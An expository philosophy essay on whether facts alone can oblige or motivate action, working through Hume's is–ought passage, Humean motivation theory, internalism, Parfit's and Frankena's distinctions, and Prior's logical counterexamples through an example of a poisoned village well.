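# Whether facts can by themselves motivate action

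## Two questions about facts: what they oblige us to do and what they move us to do

The is–ought problem concerns the step from statements about how things are to statements about what someone ought to do. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that moralists take this step without explaining it, and his complaint is now often reduced to the slogan "no 'ought' from an 'is'". People use the slogan for two different doctrines. The first is that facts alone cannot establish what anybody ought to do, and the second is that facts alone cannot motivate anybody to act.

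Suppose a villager, Ana, learns that somebody has poisoned the village well. Does it follow that she ought to warn the others? And will learning this, by itself, move her to warn them? "Move" here means that she feels at least some pull towards warning them, though she might still stay indoors out of fear of the poisoner.

Most people would quickly answer yes to both questions, but the two answers depend on different things that the story leaves out.

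### The two readings

On the obligation reading of the slogan, no statement of obligation follows from statements of fact alone. Suppose Ana knows that there is poison in the well, that her neighbours will drink from it at noon, and that they will live if she warns them. She cannot infer "I ought to warn them" from these facts unless she adds a premise such as "anyone who can easily save a life ought to do so", which itself contains an "ought". However kind Ana is, she still needs that premise, because the obligation reading is a claim about which statements follow from which.

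On the motivation reading, no fact, and no belief in a fact, is enough by itself to move an agent to act. The missing element here is Ana's concern for whether her neighbours live. If she lost that concern but kept all her beliefs, then on this reading she would still know about the poison but would not be moved to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives a medical example. A person can believe that an antibiotic cures a particular infection and feel no inclination to do anything about it. She takes the drug if she also believes that she has the infection, and either wants to get well or judges that she ought to treat it.

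Hardly anyone thinks that a belief about antibiotics or wells can move people by itself. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief can, such as "I ought to warn them" in that example. If there are moral facts, the motivation reading also covers belief in them, which makes it a much bolder claim than it first appears.

Both doctrines appear in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a conversation between the writer Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of AI, published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Harris rejected the view that we could have all the facts and still not learn from them what is good. Yudkowsky did not quite agree with that view either, but said instead that "the facts are not motivating". His example was the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.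 Such a machine could know everything about what is good and carry on making paperclips. The example does not settle whether an "ought" follows from an "is", because it leaves open whether the machine could prove that it ought to stop.

Conversely, someone might hold that no obligation ever follows from facts, but that the mere belief "those people are about to die" moves anyone who has it. This view may be wrong about human psychology, but it is consistent.

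Tyrrell McAllister, in the blog post *Sam Harris and the Is–Ought Gap*, traces the quarrels between Harris and his critics to two models of moral argument. The critics have in mind a proof, which ends in a statement containing "ought", while Harris, McAllister suggests, has in mind persuasion, which ends when the listener acts. If a friend likes chocolate chips, you can persuade them to eat some ice cream by mentioning that it contains them, without the premise "you should eat ice cream". The friend's fondness for chocolate chips is part of their psychology, not another premise in the argument. Similarly, a neighbour could get Ana running by saying "the children drink from that well", without using the word "ought", while a flawless proof that she ought to run might leave her in her chair. Persuasion does not close the gap in the proof. It only shows that Ana can do without a proof, provided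 that she is already the sort of person who is moved by such news.

### Obliged or not, moved or not

If obligation and motivation are different things, it should be possible to imagine each with and without the other.

In the ordinary case Ana ought to warn the village and feels moved to do it, but even then what obliges her and what moves her can differ. *Reasons for Action: Justification vs. Explanation*, an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Lancelot, who campaigns for the rainforest only to impress Guinevere. The campaign may well be worth supporting, but that doesn't explain why he supports it. Ana would be in the same position if she ran from door to door because the village pays for warnings.

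Suppose that Ana ought to warn the village but feels no motivation to do so. She understands the news and goes back to her breakfast. *What's Special about Humeanism* (Hubin 1999) takes it as apparent that people sometimes lack any motivation to do what they have most reason to do, and even what they judge they have most reason to do. The second claim is controversial. Some philosophers hold that if Ana felt no motivation at all, she could not sincerely judge that she ought to warn anyone. They can still accept the case as described, because Ana can have an obligation to warn the village without judging that she has one, for example if she is callous and never thinks about the matter.

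A person can also be moved to act without being obliged to. Suppose a neighbour has already told every household and locked the well, and Ana knows this. She no longer has a duty to tell anyone, but she goes anyway because she loves to be the one who brings news. If she instead stays at home, content that everyone is safe, she has neither an obligation nor a motive to go.

These cases make it plausible that "Ana ought to" and "Ana is inclined to" mean different things. But two claims can differ in meaning and still be linked by some less obvious argument, so the cases do not show that facts never entail obligations or that beliefs never motivate.

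### The terms, and Ana's case

A fact is something that is so, whether or not anyone has noticed it. For example, it might be a fact that there is poison in the well. A belief is a state of mind in which someone takes something to be so, and it can be false. A desire here means any state of mind that disposes someone to bring something about, such as Ana's wish that nobody fall ill.

This sense of "desire" is wider than the everyday one. As *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* points out, many of us say that we don't want to get out of bed, do the chores, or keep a burdensome promise, even when we are clearly motivated to do these things. Anyone who says that all motivation involves desire must therefore say that a person who gets up reluctantly has a desire to get up. But if "desire" means no more than "whatever motivates", then the claim that motivation needs desire is true by definition,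 and we learn nothing about belief from it.

Philosophers try to avoid this by defining belief and desire by their direction of fit, meaning whether the mind or the world should change when the two do not match. If a laboratory finds the well water clean, Ana's belief is wrong and she should give it up. If people fall ill, her desire that they stay well is not mistaken, and it leads her to change things in the village if she can. According to PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, beliefs function to represent the world accurately, and desires function to make the world fit them. The best-known argument that belief alone cannot motivate, from Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), starts from this contrast.

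A judgement is a verdict that someone reaches and accepts, such as Ana's "I ought to warn them". The word "judgement" leaves open whether such a verdict is a belief, which is one of the points in dispute.

The word "reason" has two senses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone. The fact that the water would kill her neighbours is a normative reason for Ana to warn them. She may also have a normative reason not to warn them. If the poisoner is holding her brother and will kill him if she talks, what she ought to do depends on how the two reasons weigh against each other. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone actually acts. If Ana runs to the neighbours because the water would kill them, that consideration is both her normative reason and her motivating reason. If she runs to them for the money, she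 still has the normative reason to warn them, but her motivating reason is the money.

Not everybody uses "motivating reason" this way. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, applies it to the mental states that cause an action, namely a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He grants that Ana attends to the danger as she deliberates, not to her own mind, but he holds that the danger motivates her only because of the desire and belief in the background. The disagreement is partly about words, but there is also a real disagreement about whether the danger or her mental states explain her action.

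### An unknown fact moves nobody

If somebody poisons the well while Ana is asleep, that fact does not move her to act, because she does not know it. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Motivation* (1997), describes a man about to jump into a canal that he has not noticed is frozen. The ice gives him a reason not to jump, but the reason does not motivate him because he does not know about the ice.

A false belief, however, can also move people to act. Suppose the laboratory mixed up its samples and the water is clean. Ana still runs from house to house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Justification, Motivation, Explanation* (2016) uses Othello to explain such cases. He kills Desdemona in light of her supposed infidelity, which is not a fact. The fact that explains the killing is that he believed she was unfaithful. Similarly, Ana acts on the supposed poison, and the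 fact that she believed the water was poisoned explains why she runs.

The motivation reading is in practice a claim about beliefs, since nobody disputes that facts do not move people who are unaware of them. Yet we say "she ran because there was poison in the well" without mentioning her belief. According to the older encyclopedia entry, Smith explains this by saying that we mention the belief only when we doubt that it is true. Jonathan Dancy, his main opponent on this point, thinks that everyday speech is right and that people normally act on facts or supposed facts about the world. But his view also requires the agent to be aware of the supposed fact.

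Ignorance makes a less obvious difference to obligation than to motivation. Judith Thomson imagined a man who comes home and flips the light switch, which by a freak coincidence will badly burn his neighbour. She accepted that he ought to leave the switch alone. Many find this hard to accept, since he could not possibly have known, and some philosophers conclude that only facts within a person's reach bear on what that person ought to do. Others, as the 2016 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, distinguish what someone ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given what they know or believe. By the first standard the sleeping Ana already ought to be up and warning people, and by the second she does nothing wrong. Whichever standard one prefers, it is at least arguable that an unknown fact bears on her obligations, but it clearly does not move her to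 act.

### Causing a desire, and doing without one

Once the question is about beliefs, the phrase "by itself" needs care. Here are three ways Ana might come to run. She may always have wanted her neighbours to live, and learned from the news about the well what that desire now required. She may have had no such desire, but come to believe that she ought to warn them, and that belief produced a new desire to warn them, which moved her to run. Or the belief that she ought to warn them may have moved her directly, without any desire.

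Opponents of the motivation reading often have in mind a belief that produces a new desire. In PhilPapers's example, the belief that one has a moral obligation to donate $200 to Oxfam produces a desire to donate it, without any earlier desire to do whatever morality requires. Every intentional act may then have a desire behind it, even when a belief produced that desire. Such a belief motivates the act "by itself" if the phrase means "without an earlier desire", but not if it means "without any desire at all".

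Philosophers disagree about whether Hume's picture of motivation allows beliefs to produce desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral motivation treats the view that moral beliefs do so as a rejection of that picture. Smith considers himself a defender of Hume's picture, yet he holds that in a rational person the belief that an action is desirable causes a desire to do it. He compares this to one belief leading to another, which is a rational process but not motivation. On his view, motivation begins only when the desire is in place. His critics Eve Garrard and David McNaughton would already call the process motivation. An argument that no action occurs without a desire does not settle whether a belief can create one, and much of the literature makes sense only if the reader keeps these two issues separate.

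### The main positions

The positions below answer different questions, so a person can hold several of them at once, though not every combination. Smith thinks the field's central problem is that three attractive claims seem inconsistent: morality is objective, moral judgement has some necessary connection with motivation, and Hume was right about what motivation consists of.

- Defenders of the obligation reading hold that Ana cannot derive "I ought to warn them" from facts unless one of her premises already contains an "ought".
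- Opponents of that reading, Harris among them, hold that statements about what she ought to do are themselves statements of fact, for instance about what will happen to the people who drink.
- The Humean theory of motivation holds that Ana acts only when a desire, distinct from all her beliefs, joins with a belief about how to satisfy it.
- Anti-Humeans hold that some beliefs, above all moral ones, can move her without the help of a separate desire.
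- Cognitivists hold that her judgement "I ought to warn them" is a belief, which can be true or false.
- Non-cognitivists hold that it expresses an attitude or a prescription instead, which would explain why people who make such judgements tend to act on them.
- Judgement internalists hold that if she sincerely judges it right to warn the village, she is necessarily moved to some degree to do it.
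- Judgement externalists hold that she could make the judgement in all sincerity and not be moved, in which case she would be what philosophers call an amoralist.
- Reasons internalists hold that the poison gives Ana a normative reason to warn people only if it could motivate her after sound deliberation.
- Reasons externalists, such as Parfit, hold that it gives her a reason whether or not any amount of sound deliberation would make her care.

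## Hume's text and why the two questions are run together

Both readings of the slogan go back to the same few pages. Hume opened Book 3 of the *Treatise*, published in 1740, with a section called *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (3.1.1). His opponents were moral rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who held that right and wrong are the same for every rational being, bind even God, and can be discovered by reason, much like truths of geometry. Hume begins with an argument about what moves people, then makes a demand about the will, and remarks on "is" and "ought" only at the end.

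### The argument from motivation

Hume's first argument has two premises. The first is that morality influences what people feel and do. He takes this from common experience, in which people avoid some acts because they think them unjust and do others because they think them obligatory. He adds that it would be pointless to teach morals if they had no such influence. The second premise is that reason alone never has such an influence, which Hume believes he proved in Book 2. He concludes that the rules of morality "are not conclusions of our reason".

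Suppose Ana judges that she ought to warn her neighbours about poison in the well, and this judgement moves her to act. She could have worked out by reasoning that the well is poisoned and who drinks from it. But if reasoning alone never moves anyone to act, her judgement must have come at least partly from something other than reasoning. Hume thinks it came from feeling, in this case her disapproval at the thought of letting them drink.

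So one premise of the argument is a version of the motivation reading, limited to what reason discovers. Another is that moral judgements influence people. Anyone who cites Hume for the view that a judgement about right and wrong cannot move us therefore attributes to him the opposite of what he holds. Hume has not yet asked whether an "ought" follows from facts.

The argument is harder to defend than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out that the first premise must mean that moral judgements move us without help from any further passion, and that Hume offers no support for this. Common experience shows only that people often avoid acts they think unjust, which they would also do if most of them had a standing wish to avoid injustice. The second premise is hard to reconcile with Hume's claim elsewhere in the *Treatise* that the belief that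 pleasure or pain is coming causes desire and aversion. Even in 3.1.1 he allows that reason can excite a passion by telling us that a suitable object of it exists. So the news about the well might frighten Ana even if she had no earlier fear of wells. Finally, Hume needs the principle that something which cannot move people cannot produce something which does. He states it ("An active principle can never be founded on an inactive") but does not defend it.

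Some commentators defend a weaker version of the argument. They take "reason" to mean the activity of comparing ideas, and "morals" to mean the activity of telling virtue from vice, so that Hume shows only that these activities are different. This version is more plausible, but it leaves open whether a belief produced by reason could cause a moral judgement.

In the middle of this argument, Hume says that passions and actions do not represent anything, so they cannot be true or false, and therefore cannot agree or conflict with reason. He infers that conforming to reason does not make an action good, nor does conflicting with it make an action bad. He also infers that reason cannot produce or prevent an action by approving or contradicting it, and so cannot be the source of moral distinctions. The first inference is about what makes an act right or wrong, while the second starts from what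 brings people to act. The two questions are hard to keep apart because Hume puts both inferences into one sentence and describes the second as a more indirect proof of "the same truth".

### Knowing virtue and conforming the will to it

Hume then turns to the claim that morality can be demonstrated like algebra. In his view, demonstration only reveals relations such as resemblance or proportion, and these also hold between lifeless things. A sapling that outgrows and kills the oak it came from stands in the same relations to its parent as a child who murders his father, but nobody blames the sapling. Hume sets two conditions for any rationalist who replies that moral relations are of a special kind. The first is that these relations must hold only between a mind's own acts and external objects, since otherwise trees could be wicked.

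The second condition, in paragraph 3.1.1.22, bears directly on motivation. Hume says the rationalists supposed that moral relations are the same for every rational being and have the same effect on every rational being's will. He objects that these are separate claims: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." To show that right and wrong are laws for every rational mind, the rationalists must establish the relations and then prove that these necessarily influence every well-disposed mind, however much such minds differ in other ways. Hume thinks nobody can prove this, because it is a causal claim, and we learn what causes what only from experience.

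If a rationalist proves that Ana ought to warn the village, he has done half of what Hume asks. He must also prove that any well-disposed mind that followed the proof would feel drawn to give the warning. By watching a thousand villagers respond that way, he would learn something about villagers, but he would not show that the next mind he meets must respond as they did.

Hume separates obligation and motivation more clearly here than anywhere else in the section. The paragraph also supports only a modest form of the motivation reading. Hume repeats in passing that no relation alone ever produces an action, but his new argument shows at most that we cannot know in advance that knowledge of virtue moves every rational mind. Such knowledge might still move a great many.

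After separating the two, Hume joins them again by making influence on the will a condition of obligation. It is unclear why a duty should fail to bind Ana merely because she might know about it and not care. Hume may only be holding the rationalists to their own assumption, which fits the way the paragraph begins. In that case, a rationalist could avoid the second condition by giving up the claim that virtue influences every rational will. Or he may have shared an assumption of his time. *Hume's Metaethics*, a chapter on his moral theory, describes how moralists of the period conflated what we are obligated to do with what we feel compelled to do, and concluded that no act is obligatory unless the agent feels impelled to perform it. Hume's wording allows either explanation.

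This also seems to conflict with the first argument, in which morals do move people. Part of the answer is that someone can feel some pull towards virtue without conforming their will to it. Another part comes from a footnote in *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*, by the philosopher Charles Pigden. He says that, on Hume's account, an alien psychologist could work out from anthropological data that human beings would approve of some practice, and so know that it was virtuous, without ever having felt approval. The alien would have moral knowledge and, as far as the example goes, no moral motive. On this account, people are moved by the feeling from which moral distinctions first arose, and someone can know about the distinctions without having the feeling.

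### From "is" to "ought"

Before he discusses "is" and "ought", Hume asks us to examine a wilful murder from every side. We find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but we do not find the vice until we look inward and notice our own disapproval. He suggests that vice and virtue are like sounds and colours, which the philosophers of his day located in the perceiver's mind.

He then adds an observation that he says may be "of some importance". In every moral system he has come across, the author begins in the ordinary way, by proving that God exists or by remarking on human affairs. Then, suddenly, every statement contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, the author should explain how it can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". He thinks attention to this point would overturn all the "vulgar systems of morality".

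The paragraph mentions neither the will nor the passions. It supports the obligation reading but not the motivation reading, though interpreters disagree about exactly what Hume is denying.

The dominant twentieth-century interpretation is that Hume is stating a law of logic: no "ought" statement follows validly from "is" statements alone. R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgements are prescriptions, called this "Hume's Law". Hume's use of the word "deduction" favours this interpretation. The philosopher Frank Snare objected that, on this reading, Hume would simply be assuming that no purely factual statement is evaluative.

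Other interpreters think Hume is denying that moral judgements state facts. If "murder is wrong" only expresses a feeling, that would explain why factual premises do not entail it. But this reading fits poorly with the lines just before, in which Hume calls our disapproval "a matter of fact" and compares vice to colours. Pigden remarks that nobody credits Hume with a non-cognitivist theory of colours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Hume can deny that a judgement comes from reason alone and still count it as a belief, since he thinks some beliefs come from the senses or from sympathy.

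On a gentler interpretation, Hume is talking about how we first discover virtue and vice. Nobody could get these ideas just by reasoning about facts, because getting them takes feelings of approval and disapproval. Once Ana has the ideas, though, she can reason from the effects of poisoning, and from how observers feel about them, to the conclusion that the poisoner is vicious. This would make Hume consistent, since he often draws such conclusions himself. But the writers he complains about presumably had moral ideas already, and he is puzzled by a step in their finished systems.

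In his own interpretation, Pigden considers who those authors were. Many leading philosophers of the time claimed that morality could be proved as rigorously as Euclid's theorems. John Locke wrote that one might derive the measures of right and wrong from the ideas of God and of ourselves as rational beings, by steps "as incontestable as those in mathematics". Hume describes this kind of argument, which moves from God and human affairs to "ought". When Locke's friend William Molyneux begged him to produce the proofs, Locke replied that not everyone could have demonstrated what Newton's book had shown to be demonstrable.

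On this interpretation, Hume argues that a moral statement can be demonstrated only if it is self-evident or follows from self-evident statements. He holds that no moral statement of any substance is self-evident, and that none follows from self-evident statements about other matters, because the conclusion would contain an "ought" that the premises lack. So nobody can demonstrate morality, though people may still come to know what is right in some other way.

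The historical evidence supports Pigden, and he can also explain why the paragraph is missing from Hume's later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. By then Hume held that hardly anything of substance outside mathematics can be demonstrated, so he no longer needed a special argument about morals. But he kept the argument from motivation, and keeping one while dropping the other is some evidence that he regarded them as separate arguments.

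### How one question passes for the other

Many readers merge Hume's paragraphs, though they are about different things, partly because he offers both arguments within a few pages and in support of one conclusion, that moral distinctions do not come from reason. It is easy to remember the conclusion and forget that he had more than one argument for it. Later labels have added to the confusion. Eggers, in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, lists names that commentators have given to the first argument alone, among them the "non-cognitivist argument", an "internalist argument" and an "antirealist argument". These names refer to different theses, about whether moral judgements are beliefs, whether they motivate, and whether there are moral facts.

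Non-cognitivism is another reason the two questions are run together, because it would account for both readings. If Ana's "I ought to warn them" expresses an attitude, that attitude is what moves her, and facts alone do not entail what she says, because she is not stating a further fact. A philosopher who accepts this theory has little need to ask which reading a given argument supports.

Neither reading proves the theory, though. Pigden argues that the gap between "is" and "ought" has a simpler explanation: apart from trivial cases, a valid argument cannot introduce a subject that its premises leave out. For example, we cannot reach a nontrivial conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, but nobody infers from this that talk of hedgehogs expresses feelings.

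Emotivism, the view that moral judgements express emotions, is also less closely connected with motivation than is usually thought. In *Emotivism and Internalism*, Mahon (2005) examined what the two best-known emotivists wrote. A. J. Ayer declined to endorse the claim that moral judgements necessarily motivate, and never argued from it. C. L. Stevenson accepted the claim, saying that "good" must have a kind of "magnetism". He once used it to argue for emotivism, but later gave up the argument. Neither man originally became an emotivist because of this claim.

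People also run the two questions together because the word "reason" has several meanings. Besides normative and motivating reasons, there is "reason" in Hume's sense, the faculty by which we discover truths. Hume thinks this faculty cannot move us, and it is easy to slide from "reason does not move her" to "she has no reason".

"Action-guiding" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a sign on the well reads "Do not drink". In one sense the sign guides action even if everybody ignores it, because it gives an instruction. In another sense it guides action only if people tend to stop drinking. Finlay (2017), in *Defining Normativity*, finds a similar ambiguity in "normative", and compares it to "healthy", which we apply both to people and to the food that is good for them. Some philosophers call a judgement normative because it is about a special kind of fact, such as what someone ought to do. Others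 call it normative because of its psychological function, such as putting pressure on choice. Two philosophers who call Ana's judgement "normative" can therefore mean quite different things.

Finally, in decent people the two usually go together. W. D. Falk, a British philosopher whose 1945 paper Mahon quotes at length, observed that when we convince a man that he ought to pay his bills, we expect some change of heart in him. Falk wrote that we should find it odd if the man answered that he now knew that he ought to pay, and why, but was "still without any incentive for doing so". That does sound odd, but the reason could be either that he has contradicted himself or that most people who see that they owe money care at least a little about paying. Everyday experience is a poor guide to which explanation is right, since we would rarely meet such a man in either case.

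### Attempts to keep them apart

Philosophers often trace the distinction between motivating and justifying reasons to Francis Hutcheson, an older contemporary of Hume who, like him, based morality on feeling. In a work of 1730, Hutcheson distinguished truths that excite an agent to act from truths that lead us to approve of the act. The fact that the village pays for warnings might excite Ana to act, while the fact that warnings save lives leads us to approve of what she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on reasons for action, Jonathan Dancy doubts that this is the modern distinction. Hutcheson's account supports that doubt, because it counts a truth of either kind as a reason only if it appeals to somebody's affections or instincts. Hutcheson did not think that anything could justify an act regardless of what people feel.

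Falk separated two things that people might mean by "ought". In 1945 he attacked philosophers who treated an obligation as a demand from outside the person. On his own account, a person is morally obliged to do something when, after full and honest reflection, the thought of doing it impels them more than the thought of doing anything else. In *"Ought" and Motivation* (1948), as Mahon quotes him, Falk says that people who acknowledge a duty and then ask for a motive as well have overlooked what they have just said. But he adds that this is so "only because of the special meaning assigned to the term".

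If by "duty" Ana means that her village demands a warning from her, she can sensibly ask what would move her to comply. If she means that on honest reflection she would feel more drawn to warn them than to do anything else, she has already mentioned a motive. So two people could disagree about whether duty needs a motive and each be right about duty in their own sense.

In 1958 the American philosopher William Frankena took the words "internal" and "external" from Falk, who had used them for the relation between an obligation and a person, and applied them to the relation between an obligation and a motive. He defined internalism as the view that nobody can "have or see that he has an obligation" without being at least disposed to act on it. The words "have or see" combine a claim about obligations with a claim about judgements. A callous Ana who has a duty to warn people, but never judges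 that she does, would be a counterexample only to the first claim. Frankena did, however, notice a difference that many later writers missed. Ayer, Hare and some others, he remarked, seemed to insist more that moral judgements are prescriptive than that they are motivating, and so might not be internalists at all.

Frankena's best-known charge was that his opponents used "reason" in two senses. They argued that moral requirements always give us reasons, that reasons must be able to motivate us, and that motivation depends on our desires. They concluded that what we are morally required to do depends on what we desire. Frankena answered that the first premise is true only of justifying reasons and the second only of motivating reasons. If he is right, the argument fails when "reason" has the same sense throughout.

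Tilley (2004), in *Justifying Reasons, Motivating Reasons, and Agent Relativism in Ethics*, thinks that the charge fails. Frankena treated a justifying reason as a reason for regarding an act as right, but there can also be a reason *for Ana* to warn her neighbours. If a wise friend tells her that she ought to warn them, that is a reason to think that she ought to, whereas the danger to their lives is a reason for her to do it, whether or not it is yet her motive. Tilley argues that both steps are plausible if "reason" has this one sense throughout. The argument may still be unsound, but to show that, a critic has to identify a false premise, not just an ambiguity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankena also seems to have mistakenly equated justifying reasons with moral ones and motivating reasons with non-moral ones. The fact that a medicine would cure me justifies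 my taking it, but it need not be a moral reason.

### Is Parfit's complaint fair?

Parfit, in *Normativity*, extends Frankena's charge to much of twentieth-century moral philosophy. He claims that many writers mistake normativity, which concerns what we ought to do or have reason to do, for the power to motivate. In his example, I am in a burning building and believe that I should jump, since nothing else will save my life. I must still decide to jump, and if I am irrational I may not. My failure to jump would not show that I had no reason to. He names Hare, Falk, Mackie, Williams, Korsgaard and the young Thomas Nagel, among others, but the charge fits some of them better than others.

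This fits Patrick Nowell-Smith, who imagined that philosophers had discovered special moral properties of rightness and wrongness. He asked, "But what if I am not interested?" and wanted to know why he should do anything about these properties. Parfit answers that if an act really had the property of being what we ought to do, we ought to do it whether or not we are interested, and Nowell-Smith's lack of interest would only be a fact about him.

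Nagel, by contrast, ran the two questions together knowingly. In his first book, *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he treated ethics as a branch of psychology. He admitted that this might look like an "illegitimate conflation" of two kinds of enquiry, but thought that the alternative was to give up the objectivity of ethics. Parfit himself calls the conflation deliberate. Falk's claim that "reasons are forces" was deliberate too. These may be bad theories, but Nagel and Falk both knew that others distinguish the things they identified.

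Parfit also quotes Christine Korsgaard, who says that an objective value would have to be "able both to tell you what to do and make you do it". The word "both" counts against his reading, since someone who thought telling and making were the same thing would hardly list them separately. Korsgaard is asking for two things, much as Hume did of the rationalists. We may wonder why a value should have to *make* anyone do anything, but that is an objection to her second requirement. She comes closer to what Parfit has in mind when she asks how an argument could show that utilitarianism is normative if it cannot motivate the reader to become a utilitarian.

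Bernard Williams is the hardest case. He describes a man who mistreats his wife and would continue to do so after any amount of informed, rational deliberation. Williams thinks we may call this man cruel but cannot truly say that he has a reason to change. In defending this view, he asks what reasons that do not depend on a person's motives "would do to these people". Parfit answers this particular question well when he replies that, in saying such people have reasons, we aim to say something true, not to influence them.

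But Williams does not need the question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, reasons internalism is a thesis about normative reasons, so its defenders must already have distinguished these from motivating ones. According to the encyclopedia's older entry, it would be unfair to accuse most contemporary internalists of simply confusing the two. On its account, they doubt whether we would still know what we were talking about if normative reasons had as little to do with motivation as their opponents suppose.

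Parfit cannot remove that doubt with a definition, because he believes that words like "reason" and "ought" can only be explained in terms of one another. He points out that the same is true of "necessary" and of words for time, which we understand well enough. This shows that a concept can make sense without a definition, but not that the concept of a reason independent of all motives makes sense. Finlay grants Parfit that ambiguity has caused much confusion in this debate, but finds signs that the two sides nonetheless disagree about the same questions.

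One can accept Parfit's distinction and still think that moral beliefs motivate people. Parfit agrees with Nagel that a belief about what we ought to do can move us without an independent desire, and he thinks a fully rational person would always try to act on such a belief. In his view, the man who stays in the burning building is irrational and still has every reason to jump.

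## Whether an obligation can be deduced from facts

The obligation reading, that no "ought" follows from facts alone, is a claim about valid arguments, which are arguments whose conclusion must be true whenever all their premises are true. One counterexample would refute this claim, and in 1960 the logician Arthur Prior published several.

Eleven years earlier, Prior had defended the claim on the principle that you can't get anything out of a valid argument that you haven't put in. Suppose someone argues, "God commands me to do this, so I ought to do it." The argument is valid only if we add "if God commands me to do something, I ought to do it", which is itself a moral principle. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, points out that Prior's principle holds for syllogisms, which were probably what Hume had in mind when he wrote of "deduction". The conclusion of a valid syllogism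 never contains a term missing from the premises. But many other kinds of argument are valid in modern logic, and Prior used some of them against his earlier view.

### Prior's counterexamples

The best-known attempt to deduce an obligation from facts has a single premise, that tea-drinking is common in England. It concludes that either this is so or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid because an "either–or" statement is true if at least one of its halves is true. The premise is a fact about English habits, and the conclusion contains an "ought".

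If the either–or statement is moral, the original argument derives an "ought" from facts. Someone might reply that the statement isn't really moral, since it gives nobody any reason to shoot anyone. Prior answers that we can then use it as a factual premise. If we add another factual premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, it follows that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral conclusion. (The added premise is false, but an argument can be valid with false premises.)

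Singer (2015) explains in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* that the same argument works with any factual statement P and any moral statement Q. If "P or Q" is an "is" sentence, then combining it with the factual sentence "not P" entails Q, which is an "ought" sentence. If "P or Q" is an "ought" sentence, then P alone entails it. So nobody can classify every sentence as either "is" or "ought", but not both, and also maintain that "is" sentences never entail an "ought" sentence. A defender of the gap must either leave some sentences unclassified or let whether a conclusion counts as an "ought" depend on the premises used to reach it.

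Prior gave other examples. If no man is over twenty feet tall, then there is no man over twenty feet tall who ought to sit in an ordinary chair. And if undertakers are church officers, then undertakers ought to be reverent if church officers ought to be.

Singer shows that the is-ought gap can't be saved by applying it only to simple conclusions of the form "so-and-so ought to do such-and-such". The restricted claim doesn't rule out that facts alone entail that either Jane ought to eat tomato soup or Ange ought to buy garlic bread, which would be astonishing. It also rules out an argument that is valid. Let "to flurg" mean to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. Then "Lauren is in front of children" entails "Lauren ought not to flurg".

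### Words that could be replaced by any others

Prior's arguments are peculiar in that they would still be valid with any other predicate in place of the moral one. For example, it is just as valid to argue that tea-drinking is common in England, so either it is common there or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs.

Pigden calls such an expression vacuous. An expression occurs vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument if the argument would stay valid whatever expression of the same grammatical type replaced it throughout the conclusion. Prior considered a similar idea, but he replaced one occurrence at a time, so he thought it didn't apply to the undertakers example. If we replace both occurrences together, we get "if church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs", which also follows.

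Pigden then proves that no predicate occurs non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it also occurs in the premises. Suppose there were an exception, with "ought to run" in the conclusion but not in the premises. Since the phrase is not vacuous, replacing it with some other predicate, perhaps "is a hedgehog", would make the argument invalid, so in some possible situation the premises are true and the new conclusion is false. If we put "ought to run" back and interpret it as applying to exactly the hedgehogs in that situation, the premises are still true, because they do not contain the phrase, and the original conclusion is false. A logically valid argument remains valid however we interpret its non-logical words, so the original argument was not valid.

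Anyone who hopes to prove a duty from facts alone faces a serious problem. If "Ana ought to warn her neighbours" followed logically from "there is poison in the well", we could replace "ought to" with "ought not to" and have an equally valid proof that Ana ought not to warn them.

The proof assumes that "ought" is not a logical word. Logical words, such as "not" and "or", keep their meaning when we reinterpret the rest, so the proof does not cover them. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies obligation, treats "ought" as a logical word, much like "necessarily". Many of its systems include the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. If that principle is a truth of logic, it follows from any premises, including purely factual ones, and the inference may fail if we replace "obligatory" with another word.

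Pigden replies that such principles are really moral doctrines. In some moral systems a person can be obliged both to do something and not to do it. Luther held that God's foreknowledge makes every human act necessary and that some of these acts are forbidden, which implies that people ought to avoid some acts they cannot avoid. He may have been wrong, but it would be odd to say he made a mistake in logic. Pigden therefore wants us to state these principles as premises, so that people can dispute them.

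Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), thinks the logic to which Pigden confines himself is too narrow. Few people would deny that "possibly it is raining" follows from "it is raining", yet that inference is not valid in his logic. Gerhard Schurz has a longer proof that allows for deontic logic. As Pigden explains it in *Hume on Is and Ought*, if we could derive from facts that we ought to smite the godless, we could equally derive that we ought to smite the godly. Schurz has to assume that the logic contains no principle linking what is the case to what ought to be.

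### Keeping the facts and changing the standards

Singer asks what people want from a moral argument. Two people might agree that tea-drinking is common in England but disagree about whether to shoot New Zealanders. Prior's conclusion will not help them, because it has consequences for New Zealanders only if tea-drinking is *not* common. Singer therefore restates the gap as the claim that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a *relevantly* normative conclusion, one with implications for what ought to happen in the situations the premises describe.

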